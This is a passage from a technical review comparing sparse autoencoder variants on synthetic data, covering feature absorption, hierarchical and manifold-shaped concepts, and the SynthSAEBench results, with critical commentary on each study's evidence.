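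Averages over features can hide absorption. In this example, the parent's latent has exactly the right direction and fires in 80% of the samples where it should, for an F1 of 0.89. The child's latent has a perfect F1, so the pair averages 0.94. The problem is clearer in the dictionary, where the child's latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its feature.

Peng and colleagues predict that lost parent features return at larger widths, and they describe three stages. A small SAE learns one latent for a whole family, a medium one learns a latent for each parent-child combination, and a large one learns the parent and the children separately. Most tree experiments give the SAE one latent per planted feature, so they can't test the last stage.

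### The tree built for Matryoshka

Absorption increases the reconstruction error in Matryoshka's nested loss. Suppose one prefix of the latent list contains only the parent's latent. If that latent fires whenever the parent does, the prefix misses only the child, giving an error of 1 in 5% of samples, or 0.05 on average. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the prefix outputs nothing on those samples and the average error is 0.10. Absorption reduces each prefix's penalty by at most $0.05\lambda$, so with a small $\lambda$ the nested loss keeps the parent's latent firing. Tilting that latent slightly towards the child still lowers the prefix's loss, so Matryoshka replaces absorption with a little hedging.

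Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea by training a Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary ReLU SAE, each with 20 latents, on their firing-based tree. The tree has 20 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is either on or off. The target L0 is 1.23, the true average number of active features. For the Matryoshka SAE, they drew ten random prefix lengths for every batch, so the design didn't fix in advance how many latents should serve as parents.

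In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when a child fired, and the latents for parents and children pointed in similar directions. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing, and each latent matched one planted feature and overlapped only slightly with the rest.

The calculation above predicts this result, so there is little reason to doubt it, but the experiment doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The evidence is heat maps and sample activations, with no recovery score or spread across seeds, and the only baseline is a ReLU SAE. The paper also lists the controller that adjusts L0 towards the true average as specific to Matryoshka, so the two SAEs may have had different L0.

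### Matching Pursuit and overlapping siblings

*From Flat to Hierarchical* extends the same code to BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit. Its tree has 11 top-level features, three of which have three children each. Every sample contains one top-level feature and at most one child, with magnitudes around 1.5. Parents and children are perpendicular. Features with the same parent have a cosine similarity of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, so the experiment varies directional correlation without changing the firing pattern.

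| Cosine between siblings | Matching Pursuit | Matryoshka | ReLU and BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact recovery | Avoids absorption in some runs, but siblings get negative cosines | Absorption |
| 0.3 | Exact recovery | Sometimes less absorption; misses the overlap between siblings | Absorption; part of the overlap |
| 0.6 | Keeps the tree better than the overlap | Misses the overlap | Part of the overlap, often too weak |
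| 0.9 | Degrades, keeping the tree at the expense of the overlap | Degrades | Degrade; some overlap among children |

Matryoshka did worse here than on the tree its designers used. When the sibling features were perpendicular, two of the four runs shown failed outright. In the other two, the siblings' latents had negative cosines with one another, which slight hedging would explain. If the parent's latent contains a little of each child, the latent for child A has to subtract the unwanted parts of B and C, so the siblings' latents point partly away from one another.

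Matching Pursuit's advantage is clear at the two lower settings, but the generator suits it unusually well because features that fire together are always perpendicular. Given the planted directions, Matching Pursuit would decode every sample correctly. An absent sibling's dot product is at most 0.9 times that of the feature present, so Matching Pursuit never selects the sibling, and subtracting the selected feature leaves the other active feature intact. Its difficulty at 0.9 must therefore come from learning the directions, not from greedy selection. This tree never produces a sample like the hand-worked one, in which two overlapping features were active at once and Matching Pursuit chose the wrong second feature.

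The other SAEs trained towards an average L0 of 1.36, while Matching Pursuit kept adding latents until the residual was small or the set of active latents stopped changing.

The paper presents Matching Pursuit as a tool for one kind of structure, not as a superior SAE, and warns that it may be poorly suited to flat data. In the sweeps with independent features, Matching Pursuit collapsed when firing rates were very unequal, which partly supports this warning.

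### When a parent latent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a single parent latent replaces the children's latents. In its generator, the parent is a direction $v$ that all $K$ children share, not a separate feature that fires. Child $i$ has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where the residuals $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. Each child fires independently.

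They compare two ways to encode a sample with $k$ active children when every active latent costs $\lambda$. Using $k$ child latents gives no error and costs $\lambda k$. Using one latent along $v$ costs $\lambda$ but misses all the residuals, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. For $k \ge 2$, the parent latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.375.

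The threshold fell within 15% of the observed transition in all 30 tested combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. This test computed the losses of the same two strategies on sampled data without training an SAE, so it mainly confirms that the formula still holds after averaging over different numbers of active children. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they matched the prediction to within one step of $k$ in 12 of 16 combinations. All four misses were in families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's residuals. TopK limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing each one, so the formula is only an approximation for these SAEs.

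A stress sweep with 507 rows of results covers more settings, varying the correlation between siblings from 0 to 0.6, each child's firing probability from 0.1 to 0.7, and family size up to 64. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bound predicts where absorption occurs throughout the sweep. They support this with plots but report no hit rate comparable to the 12 of 16, so it is hard to tell how accurate the bound is at the extremes.

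They also derive thresholds for two variants. For Matryoshka, the threshold falls to $\alpha^2$, or 0.25 in the example. For Archetypal SAEs, whose learned directions must be weighted averages of training samples, it falls to about 0.23 in a family of eight. Both variants should therefore use the parent-only code at weaker penalties than an ordinary SAE does. Both derivations are heuristic, and the one for Matryoshka assumes that the first latent points exactly along $v$. Their plot comparing the variants uses activations from Pythia-160M, so the planted data don't yet support a ranking.

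Matryoshka could have more absorption in this sense and less in the original one. Zhang and colleagues see no conflict with earlier reports that Matryoshka reduces absorption, because those reports concern latents that fail to fire on some of the inputs where they should. "Less absorption" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the parent's latent or the children's latents are missing.

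Extending this work to language models was difficult. In a preregistered test on 50 word families (such as a category and its members) in Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues expected a correlation of −0.6 or lower between their threshold and a measure of absorption. They found +0.41 and traced much of the discrepancy to family size. A new measure, based on decoder directions and fixed before they scored a fresh set of families, gave correlations of −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. These results are reasonable evidence that SAE directions reflect word families, but weaker evidence for the formula, which depends on how many children are active at once.

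### Nested pairs in superposition

The trees for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit have as many dimensions as features, so they involve no superposition. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 random directions in 64 dimensions and linked some or all of them in parent-child pairs. The full plan, from a research agenda called MAIS, has 165 cells, one for each combination of 11 proportions of nested pairs, five L1 penalties and three SAE widths. Plascencia ran ten of these cells with 20 initialisations each, for a total of 200 fits.

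No fit recovered all the features at a cosine similarity of 0.95, and none had a latent that merged a pair. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches, or 0.4%, met the threshold. The median feature's closest latent had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the cell, while random latents would give about 0.35. The SAEs still reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

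Short training doesn't seem to be the cause. In the best-aligned cell with 256 latents, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary minibatch training reached the same plateau about 64 times faster, which made it practical to run all 165 cells. Those 3,300 extra fits also showed no full recovery or merging, although a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover everything.

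The range of penalties is a more likely cause. In 64 dimensions, 128 latents can reproduce any activation exactly if they point both ways along 64 perpendicular axes, with half of them active at a time. When half the pairs are nested, the total activation of this code is about 24, compared with about 9 for the true coefficients. At the strongest penalty in the plan, 0.01, using the true coefficients lowers the penalty term by only 0.15, about 2% of the loss from reconstructing nothing. An SAE with the planted directions would therefore have to explain about 98% of the variance before its sparser code gave a lower loss, and the threshold is higher for weaker penalties. A one-pass encoder is unlikely to reach it in superposition. In the easiest setting of Choi and colleagues' sweep, L1 SAEs with nearly perfect directions explained only 66%.

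That setting also had four features per dimension, but Choi and colleagues had tuned the penalty to give a sensible L0. At Plascencia's strongest penalty, 45–48% of latents were active, close to the half expected from the dense solution. But alignment peaked at a penalty of 0.003 and fell at 0.01, so a stronger penalty might not be enough by itself. Starting an SAE at the planted directions and comparing its final loss with that of the diffuse solution would help settle the question.

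The four-feature experiment used an even weaker penalty, 0.00003, and did not have this problem. Its features were perpendicular, so a one-pass encoder could reconstruct them perfectly, and the penalty only had to determine which perfect solution the model learned.

The diffuse-phase study therefore provides little evidence about absorption, since an SAE without a parent latent can't develop a gap in one. The share of nested pairs had almost no effect, but the comparison isn't clean because nesting also made each child 32 times rarer. Width had a larger effect. At one setting, doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. The study used only L1 SAEs, so it doesn't show whether TopK, Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit would do better on the same data.

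### Data built to a variant's own assumptions

The adaptive graph SAE, which Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, introduced, learns a graph in which a latent can have no parents, one parent or several. Training alternates between choosing parents for each latent and adjusting the latents to fit the graph. The method accepts a set of parents if

- the parents usually all fire when the child does,
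- the child's contribution to the reconstruction resembles the sum of its parents' contributions, and
- the child still reduces the error when its parents are present.

The planted data have 24 features in 24 dimensions. Eight features have no parent, eight have one and eight have two. A child fires only when all its parents do. Linked features have correlated directions and share a scale when active. The generator therefore builds in the co-firing and resemblance that the method searches for.

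The resemblance rule depends heavily on this match. For a child with one parent of equal magnitude, the paper's score is $2\cos\theta - 1$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their directions, so the score is positive only if the cosine is above 0.5. Parents and children are perpendicular in the Matching Pursuit tree, so the method would reject every true parent even if it had found all the features.

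| Variant | Features recovered (of 24) | Correct parent sets (of 24) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 24 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 19 | 8 | 0.92 |
| HSAE | 23 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 8 | 0.91 |
| Adaptive graph SAE | 24 | 24 | 1.00 |

The ordinary SAE and Matryoshka don't produce a graph, so the eight parent sets they get right are those of the features without parents. HSAE and Tree SAE allow each latent at most one parent, so they can't represent both parents of the eight features that have two. The new method gets every parent set right, which shows that it can learn a structure these designs exclude. This doesn't show better feature recovery, because the ordinary SAE also found all 24 features.

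Matryoshka's score of 19 doesn't establish that its advantage on trees reverses here, because the criterion can't detect absorption reliably. Shen and colleagues count a feature as recovered at a cosine similarity of 0.80. If a parent and child have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, a latent that points along their sum has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the child, which passes the threshold whenever $\rho$ is at least 0.28. The ordinary SAE could therefore absorb parents and still score 24, and only measuring the recall of the parent latents would show whether it did.

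Tree SAE's low score is harder to explain. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds in the rule that a child fires only with its parent, and the planted data follow that rule exactly. Tree SAE allows each child only one parent, which affects a third of the features, but it missed more than half. Another team's implementation and settings may account for some of the gap.

Cao and colleagues also argue that the firing rule alone doesn't make two latents parent and child. In one of their SAEs, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, although the concepts are unrelated. They therefore also require both latents to align with the child's concept. If they are right, a generator that imposes only the firing rule leaves out part of what makes a hierarchy, but adding correlated directions favours methods designed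 to find them.

A generator that matches a variant's assumptions is a fair test of whether its training works. The loss might have had a different minimum, or gradient descent might have stalled, so success is evidence that the training works and failure would count heavily against it. Such a generator can also expose a limitation in older designs, such as a tree that allows each feature only one parent. It can't show that language models contain features of the planted kind, or that the variant would still outperform other designs if one assumption failed. A more demanding test of the adaptive graph SAE would make linked directions perpendicular or let magnitudes vary independently. A more demanding test of Matching Pursuit would let overlapping siblings fire together.

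## Experiments with curved, clustered and multidimensional concepts

Every generator so far represents a feature as one direction with a magnitude, but some concepts in real networks have more structure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that days of the week lie on a circle and years on a helix in the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When "day of the week" is active, the activation also has to specify which day, and a single magnitude does that poorly.

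To plant such a concept, the experimenter replaces the direction with a low-dimensional surface, or manifold:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of active concepts and $m_i$ is a point on the manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ of concept $i$. A linear feature is the special case where $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a ray. A circle has one degree of freedom, the angle, but spans two dimensions of activation space.

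Other experiments use clustered data, where each cluster is a concept and each sample comes from a single cluster instead of being a sum of several concepts. This difference matters because the variant that does best on clusters has trouble with manifolds that add together.

### Where each latent can fire

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe an SAE's nonlinearity as a projection. It replaces the pre-activations $p$ with the nearest point in an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

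$$\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}(p) = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \|\pi - p\|^2$$

The allowed set for the ReLU in an L1 SAE contains every vector without negative entries. TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries are nonzero. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a step function, and the step function is a projection onto the corners of a cube.

The allowed set limits the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. An L1 or JumpReLU latent fires when $w \cdot x$ exceeds a fixed threshold, so its region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same should be true of a trained BatchTopK SAE, although Hindupur and colleagues did not test one. In their version of TopK, the latents share a centre but have no individual biases, so moving $x$ twice as far from the centre doubles every score and the same $k$ latents still score highest. Which latents fire therefore depends on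 the direction of $x$ from the centre, not its distance.

This account predicts that L1 and JumpReLU will fail on a concept that no flat boundary separates from the others. TopK should fail when two concepts lie at the same angle and differ only in distance, or when concepts need different numbers of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to avoid these failures. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and the code depends on how far $x$ is from each prototype:

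$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|^2$$

Sparsemax projects its input onto the set of non-negative vectors that sum to 1. It subtracts a common threshold from every entry, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the rest add up to 1. The number of active latents can therefore vary between samples. Suppose three prototypes have squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 from a sample. The code is $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ with $\lambda = 4$. SpaDE learns $\lambda$ during training, which also uses a penalty $\sum_i z_i \|x - w_i\|^2$ to pull active prototypes towards the data.

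SpaDE differs less from the other variants than the distances suggest. Expanding the square gives

$$-\lambda\|x-w_i\|^2 = 2\lambda\, w_i \cdot x - \lambda\|w_i\|^2 - \lambda\|x\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every latent, so sparsemax ignores it. This leaves a linear score with a bias for each latent, followed by a threshold that depends on all the latents' scores. A TopK SAE with a bias for each latent could also have bounded regions, so the restriction to angles applies to the version Hindupur and colleagues trained, not to every TopK SAE.

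### Clusters that no flat boundary separates

Hindupur and colleagues tested separability using SAEs with 128 latents and six Gaussian clusters in two dimensions. The clusters were 60° apart, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. A straight line can easily separate each outer cluster from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the three outer centres, so any half-plane that covers an inner cluster also covers at least one outer cluster.

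L1 and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one. These scores summarise the five best latents for each concept. Simple geometry gives almost the same limit for an inner cluster. A latent that points straight at an inner cluster also fires on both neighbouring outer clusters, so its precision is one third, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. A tilted boundary could exclude one neighbour and raise F1 to about 0.67, but no half-plane could do much better. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters, although it sometimes split a cluster into smaller parts.

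TopK's middling scores on both are harder to interpret. All six clusters lie at different angles, so angular regions could separate them, and the experiment doesn't test the weakness that the theory predicts for TopK. The choice of $k$ is a more likely cause, since the smallest value was 4 and every sample contains only one concept. Hindupur and colleagues also found that TopK reconstructed the data best by using two latents as a coordinate system for the whole plane, which leaves no latent for any particular cluster. Averaging over five latents also lowered TopK's scores, since its single best latent captured the outer cluster quite well.

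An inner cluster can still be recoverable from several L1 latents together. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a different team from the one behind HiPACE, treat a concept as a set of samples and look for a group of latents that all fire on exactly that set. They prove two conditions for ReLU latents:

- One latent can separate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept doesn't touch the convex hull of all the other samples. (The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them.)
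- Several latents can do so if and only if the convex hull of the concept contains none of the other samples, including their limit points.

The inner clusters fail the first condition but essentially meet the second, so a few half-planes can together enclose one. A ring-shaped concept with another concept in the middle fails both, and no number of ReLU latents firing together can isolate it.

Even when a fence is possible, it can need many latents. For a smooth convex concept in $r$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that $m$ latents can shrink the error in proportion to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Doubling the number of latents cuts this bound by 75% at $r=2$ but by only 13% at $r=11$.

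In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with eight disjoint clusters in two dimensions, a single ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.41 on a surrounded cluster, and seven latents together reached 0.89. For TopK, one latent reached 0.44 and three together reached 0.96. These figures are optimistic because they used the labels to rank the latents, chose the group size by test score and reported the best of ten seeds. The results still show that a low single-latent F1 doesn't mean the SAE has lost the concept.

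A second data set had 12 partly overlapping clusters and no planted hierarchy, yet the SAEs seemed to find one. For each cluster, Zhang and colleagues identified the latents that fire on all its training examples and mapped the region where those latents fire together. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70–73% of their inner neighbours. An inner cluster can therefore look like the parent of an outer one just because of where it lies, so an apparent tree in an SAE trained on a language model may not reflect a real hierarchy.

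### Concepts with different numbers of dimensions

The second test by Hindupur and colleagues used five Gaussian clusters in a 128-dimensional space and SAEs with 512 latents each. The clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively, and the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. L1, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and explained 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters across settings. With one choice of settings, the number of latents SpaDE activated for each cluster almost equalled that cluster's dimension.

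The threshold for TopK is uncertain because the tested values of $k$ double each time. For the six-dimensional cluster, $k=4$ was too small and $k=8$ was enough, so the threshold could be below 6. The main result is still convincing. TopK recovered nearly all the planted directions in some linear data, where a fixed $k$ was nearly right for most samples, but no single $k$ suits concepts of both 6 and 126 dimensions. BatchTopK can activate more latents for some samples than for others, so it should do better here, but nobody trained it on these data.

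SpaDE led in both tests, but its designers chose data with the properties they had built it to handle. The concepts in the data are also mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. SpaDE again reached an F1 of 1 in their test on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, but those concepts are mutually exclusive too, because each word has one part of speech.

### Curved concepts that add together

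Prototypes work poorly when several concepts are active at once. Suppose each sample is the sum of a point on one unit circle and a point on another, in perpendicular planes. Every sample then lies at a distance of 1 from the first circle, and so does any prototype placed among the samples. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each prototype represents a combination of concepts, so if ten prototypes cover one circle, covering all the combinations takes about a hundred. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while the L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained at least 84%. Poor tuning could account for some of that gap, but the gap is consistent with the proof.

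An ordinary SAE can represent a manifold in several ways, according to Bhalla and colleagues. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's dimensions and fires across all of it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own patch. In *dilution*, many latents redundantly cover each patch.

One experiment used synthetic data with 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in 128 dimensions, with four active per sample. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and $k$ from 3 to 25. To measure capture, they kept only a few latents per manifold, about as many as it has dimensions, and calculated how much of the manifold's true contribution those latents reconstructed. This score, restricted $R^2$, peaked near $k=4$. Smaller $k$ led to shattering and larger $k$ to dilution.

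The location of the peak is puzzling because four of these manifolds take up about ten dimensions on average, so an SAE with four active latents can't fully capture most of them. A different measure, based on which latents fire together, separated the manifolds most cleanly at $k$ of about 8 to 16, which is closer to what the dimensions imply. The data are also easier than they look, because all 48 manifolds together need at most 126 dimensions. There is therefore no superposition by the paper's definition, and the theorem that rules out exact recovery by one-pass encoders doesn't apply.

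Bhalla and colleagues trained only TopK on the planted manifolds, so their synthetic results don't show how the variants compare. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average over five variants showed dilution.

### Whether extra latents go to waste

A wider SAE may use its extra latents to cover smaller patches of a manifold it already represents. An L1 penalty encourages this because the finer coverage lowers total activation. Four latents, pointing in both directions along two axes, can reconstruct any point on a unit circle with an average total activation of 1.27. With ideal coefficients, eight evenly spaced latents lower the average to 1.05, and 24 lower it to 1.01.

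*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives when using latents to fit a manifold would crowd out rarer features. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n$ latents reduce the loss on a manifold to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the SAE grows. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

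Michaud and colleagues' L1 SAEs kept lowering the loss by tiling circles and spheres of fixed radius. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs didn't tile. A generator that fixes every magnitude at 1 could therefore exaggerate the tiling problem. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether language models resemble the fixed or the varying case.

### Latents in blocks

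Block-sparse featurizers do better on summed manifolds. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the latents into small blocks and keep the $k$ blocks with the largest norm:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in T} z_g D_g, \qquad T = \text{the } k \text{ blocks with the largest } \|z_g\|$$

Each block $D_g$ holds a few directions, and its coordinates $z_g$ can be negative, so one block can represent a whole circle. On planted lines and manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variance of a concept's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE and 99% for an oracle.

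*Subspace-aware* SAEs use the same selection rule. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that when one block is active per sample, every minimum of the loss recovers a multidimensional feature's subspace in a single block. Training is less reliable when each sample is a sum of several concepts. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) planted 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds in 128 dimensions, with four active per sample. These concepts need at least 192 dimensions, so they are in superposition. The table gives the average share of each concept's variance recovered.

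| Method | Independent firing | Correlated firing |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, one latent per concept | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| TopK SAE, latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| TopK SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The first row makes the SAE look worse than it is, because a single non-negative latent can explain at most a quarter of the variance of a circle centred on zero. Grouping the latents after training gives a fairer comparison and reduces the block design's lead from 0.41 to 0.12. With correlated firing, the lead over the best grouping method grows to 0.18, because grouping relies on which latents fire together and is less reliable when concepts are correlated.

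The block-sparse featurizer was given the correct number of active blocks and enough dimensions in each, but it still split some manifolds between two blocks, even when concepts fired independently. Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't prevent this, and raising $k$ from 4 to 8 made it split every concept. A new selection rule, which skips a block that overlaps too much with one already chosen, raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data.

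Blocks also have the drawback that they can merge linear features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three in one three-dimensional block. When they mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, the ideal assignment had a lower loss, but none of four selection rules produced it in training.

### Scores without a planted direction

Dictionary MCC has no clear meaning for a circle, because many pairs of directions describe its plane equally well. If an SAE learns a pair rotated by 45° from the experimenter's, each cosine similarity is only 0.71, even though the plane is correct. Code MCC has the same problem, because a point's coordinates depend on which pair is used. Tiling can raise MMCS, since with enough latents around the circle, one will be close to any chosen direction.

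Firing F1 is still defined but can mislead. A latent that fires on one eighth of a circle, and never when the circle is absent, has an F1 of 0.22, even though eight such latents could together detect the concept perfectly. Explained variance still measures reconstruction, but it doesn't show how the SAE has divided the concept. Scores for groups of latents are more informative if the comparison fixes the group size and how groups are chosen.

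None of these studies varies the degree of nonlinearity along with true sparsity or firing correlation. Jerpelea and Ananthram come closest by testing both independent and correlated firing, but half of their concepts are curved in both cases and four are always active. None of the studies trains Matching Pursuit on planted manifolds, so its claimed advantage on nonlinear features remains untested there.

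A generator could plant arcs instead of full circles. An arc of 0° is an ordinary linear feature. One direction accounts for 91% of the average squared length at 60° and half at 180°. Varying the arc's angle, the number of active concepts and their firing correlation in combination would show how much curvature it takes to change the ranking of sparse autoencoder variants.

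## A 16,384-feature benchmark that varies one property at a time

The small experiments each isolate one difficulty, so they don't test how well an SAE variant performs when superposition, correlated firing and hierarchy occur together. SynthSAEBench combines all three in one generator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to compare L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs under one protocol, then changed the generator's settings one at a time.

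### How the generator builds an activation

Each sample takes five steps:

1. *Draw correlated scores.* Every feature gets a score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores have the correlation matrix $\Sigma = FF^{\top} + \text{diag}(\delta)$, where $F$ is a random matrix with 25 columns and entries of typical size 0.1, and $\delta$ keeps each variance at 1.
2. *Turn scores into firings.* Feature $i$ fires if its score exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p_i$.
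3. *Draw magnitudes.* Each firing feature gets the magnitude $\max(0,\ \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. The mean $\mu_i$ runs from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest.
4. *Apply the trees.* Working down from the roots, the generator turns off every child whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are still on, it keeps one at random. It then scales the child's magnitude up or down with its parent's.
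5. *Add up.* The activation is the weighted sum of the feature directions plus a constant bias.

Step 4 would make child features far rarer than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities in step 2. Suppose a parent fires in 20% of samples and each of its four children should fire in 5%. Without a correction, each child would fire in only about 0.9% of samples. The generator divides the child's probability by the parent's, which gives 0.25, and multiplies the result by 1.75 to allow for competition between siblings. Each child then fires in about 4.5% of samples. Plascencia's nested pairs had no such correction.

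The feature directions start as random unit vectors, and a short optimisation pushes them slightly further apart. A feature's absolute cosine similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The trees affect only firing and magnitude, so the directions of a parent and child are usually close to perpendicular.

The correlations from step 1 are weak. The formula for $\Sigma$ typically gives two scores a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. For two features that each fire in 10% of samples, the resulting firing correlation is only about 0.02, compared with 0.4 in the five-feature experiment on L0. The trees create much stronger dependence because a child never fires without its parent.

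### Trees and the narrow SAE

The default model has 128 trees. Every node has four children, down to a depth of three, so the trees contain $128 \times (1+4+16+64) = 10{,}880$ features. The other 5,504 belong to no tree. Firing probabilities follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 0.5 and range from 0.0005 to 0.4.

The trees matter even more than these totals show, because almost everything useful for a narrow SAE to learn is hierarchical. Chanin's later description of the model numbers features from most to least frequent, with the trees first, level by level. The 4,096 most frequent features, one for each latent at the recommended width, therefore all belong to trees, and 2,688 of them have children.

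The benchmark tests Matryoshka at scale on the kind of data it was designed for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave it prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three roughly match the data's hierarchy, whether or not they intended this. The first equals the number of roots, and the next two are not far from the 640 features in the top two levels and the 2,688 in the top three.

The recommended SAE width is 4,096 latents because a language model presumably has more features than any SAE has latents. At this width, about nine of the 34 features active in a typical sample have no latent, which affects the interpretation of two of the scores.

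By a rough estimate from the firing rates and magnitudes, an SAE that returned the exact coefficients of the 4,096 most frequent features and nothing else would explain only about three quarters of the variance. A variant that explains more is using its latents to approximate something other than their own features, so higher explained variance isn't necessarily better.

Dictionary MCC also has a ceiling below 1. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a follow-up post on the benchmark, reports training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, which removes all encoder error. The decoder reached a dictionary MCC of about 0.87. The shortfall is probably due to hedging, because a decoder can reduce its squared error by mixing in correlated features that have no latent.

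### The main comparison

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each variant on 200 million samples with L0 from 15 to 45, using five seeds per setting. Their documentation gives exact scores at L0 values of 25 and 20. An L0 of 25 matches the average number of active features among the 4,096 most frequent, and some variants do better at 20. Standard deviations across seeds are below 0.005.

| Variant | Firing F1, L0 25 | Firing F1, L0 20 | Dictionary MCC, L0 25 | Dictionary MCC, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 25 | Explained variance, L0 20 |
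|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.604 | 0.583 | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.795 | 0.791 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.753 | 0.792 | 0.789 |
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.770 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.444 | 0.693 | 0.675 | 0.835 | 0.827 |

Matryoshka has the best firing F1 at both settings, peaking at about 0.88 over the whole range. Matching Pursuit explains the most variance but has the worst F1. Matryoshka also explains less variance than BatchTopK, as its designers said it would.

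Matryoshka's lead depends on L0. On dictionary MCC, it beats BatchTopK by 0.035 at an L0 of 25 but trails by 0.007 at 20, a small gap but larger than the spread between seeds. Its F1 lead shrinks from 0.15 at an L0 of 25 to 0.04 at 20. Chanin, who retrained the same five variants for an audit of benchmark metrics, found that F1 falls steadily as L0 rises for every variant except Matryoshka, which peaks at an L0 of about 25 to 30. If each variant used its own best L0, BatchTopK and JumpReLU would reach an F1 of at least 0.82. Matryoshka would still lead, but by no more than about 0.06, compared with 0.15 at an L0 of 25.

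F1 falls partly because some latents must fire wrongly when L0 exceeds the number of features present. If 45 latents fire but only 25 of their features are present, about 20 of them must be wrong, so F1 calculated over all firings together can be at most 0.71. Consistent with this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

Supervised classifiers trained on the activations, one for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, had a mean F1 of 0.974. Each classifier is a single linear readout with a threshold, as is each latent in a JumpReLU or trained BatchTopK SAE. A one-pass encoder can therefore detect the features much better than the SAEs do, so the amortisation gap can't be the main reason for their lower scores here. The SAEs fail to find the right readouts when they train without labels.

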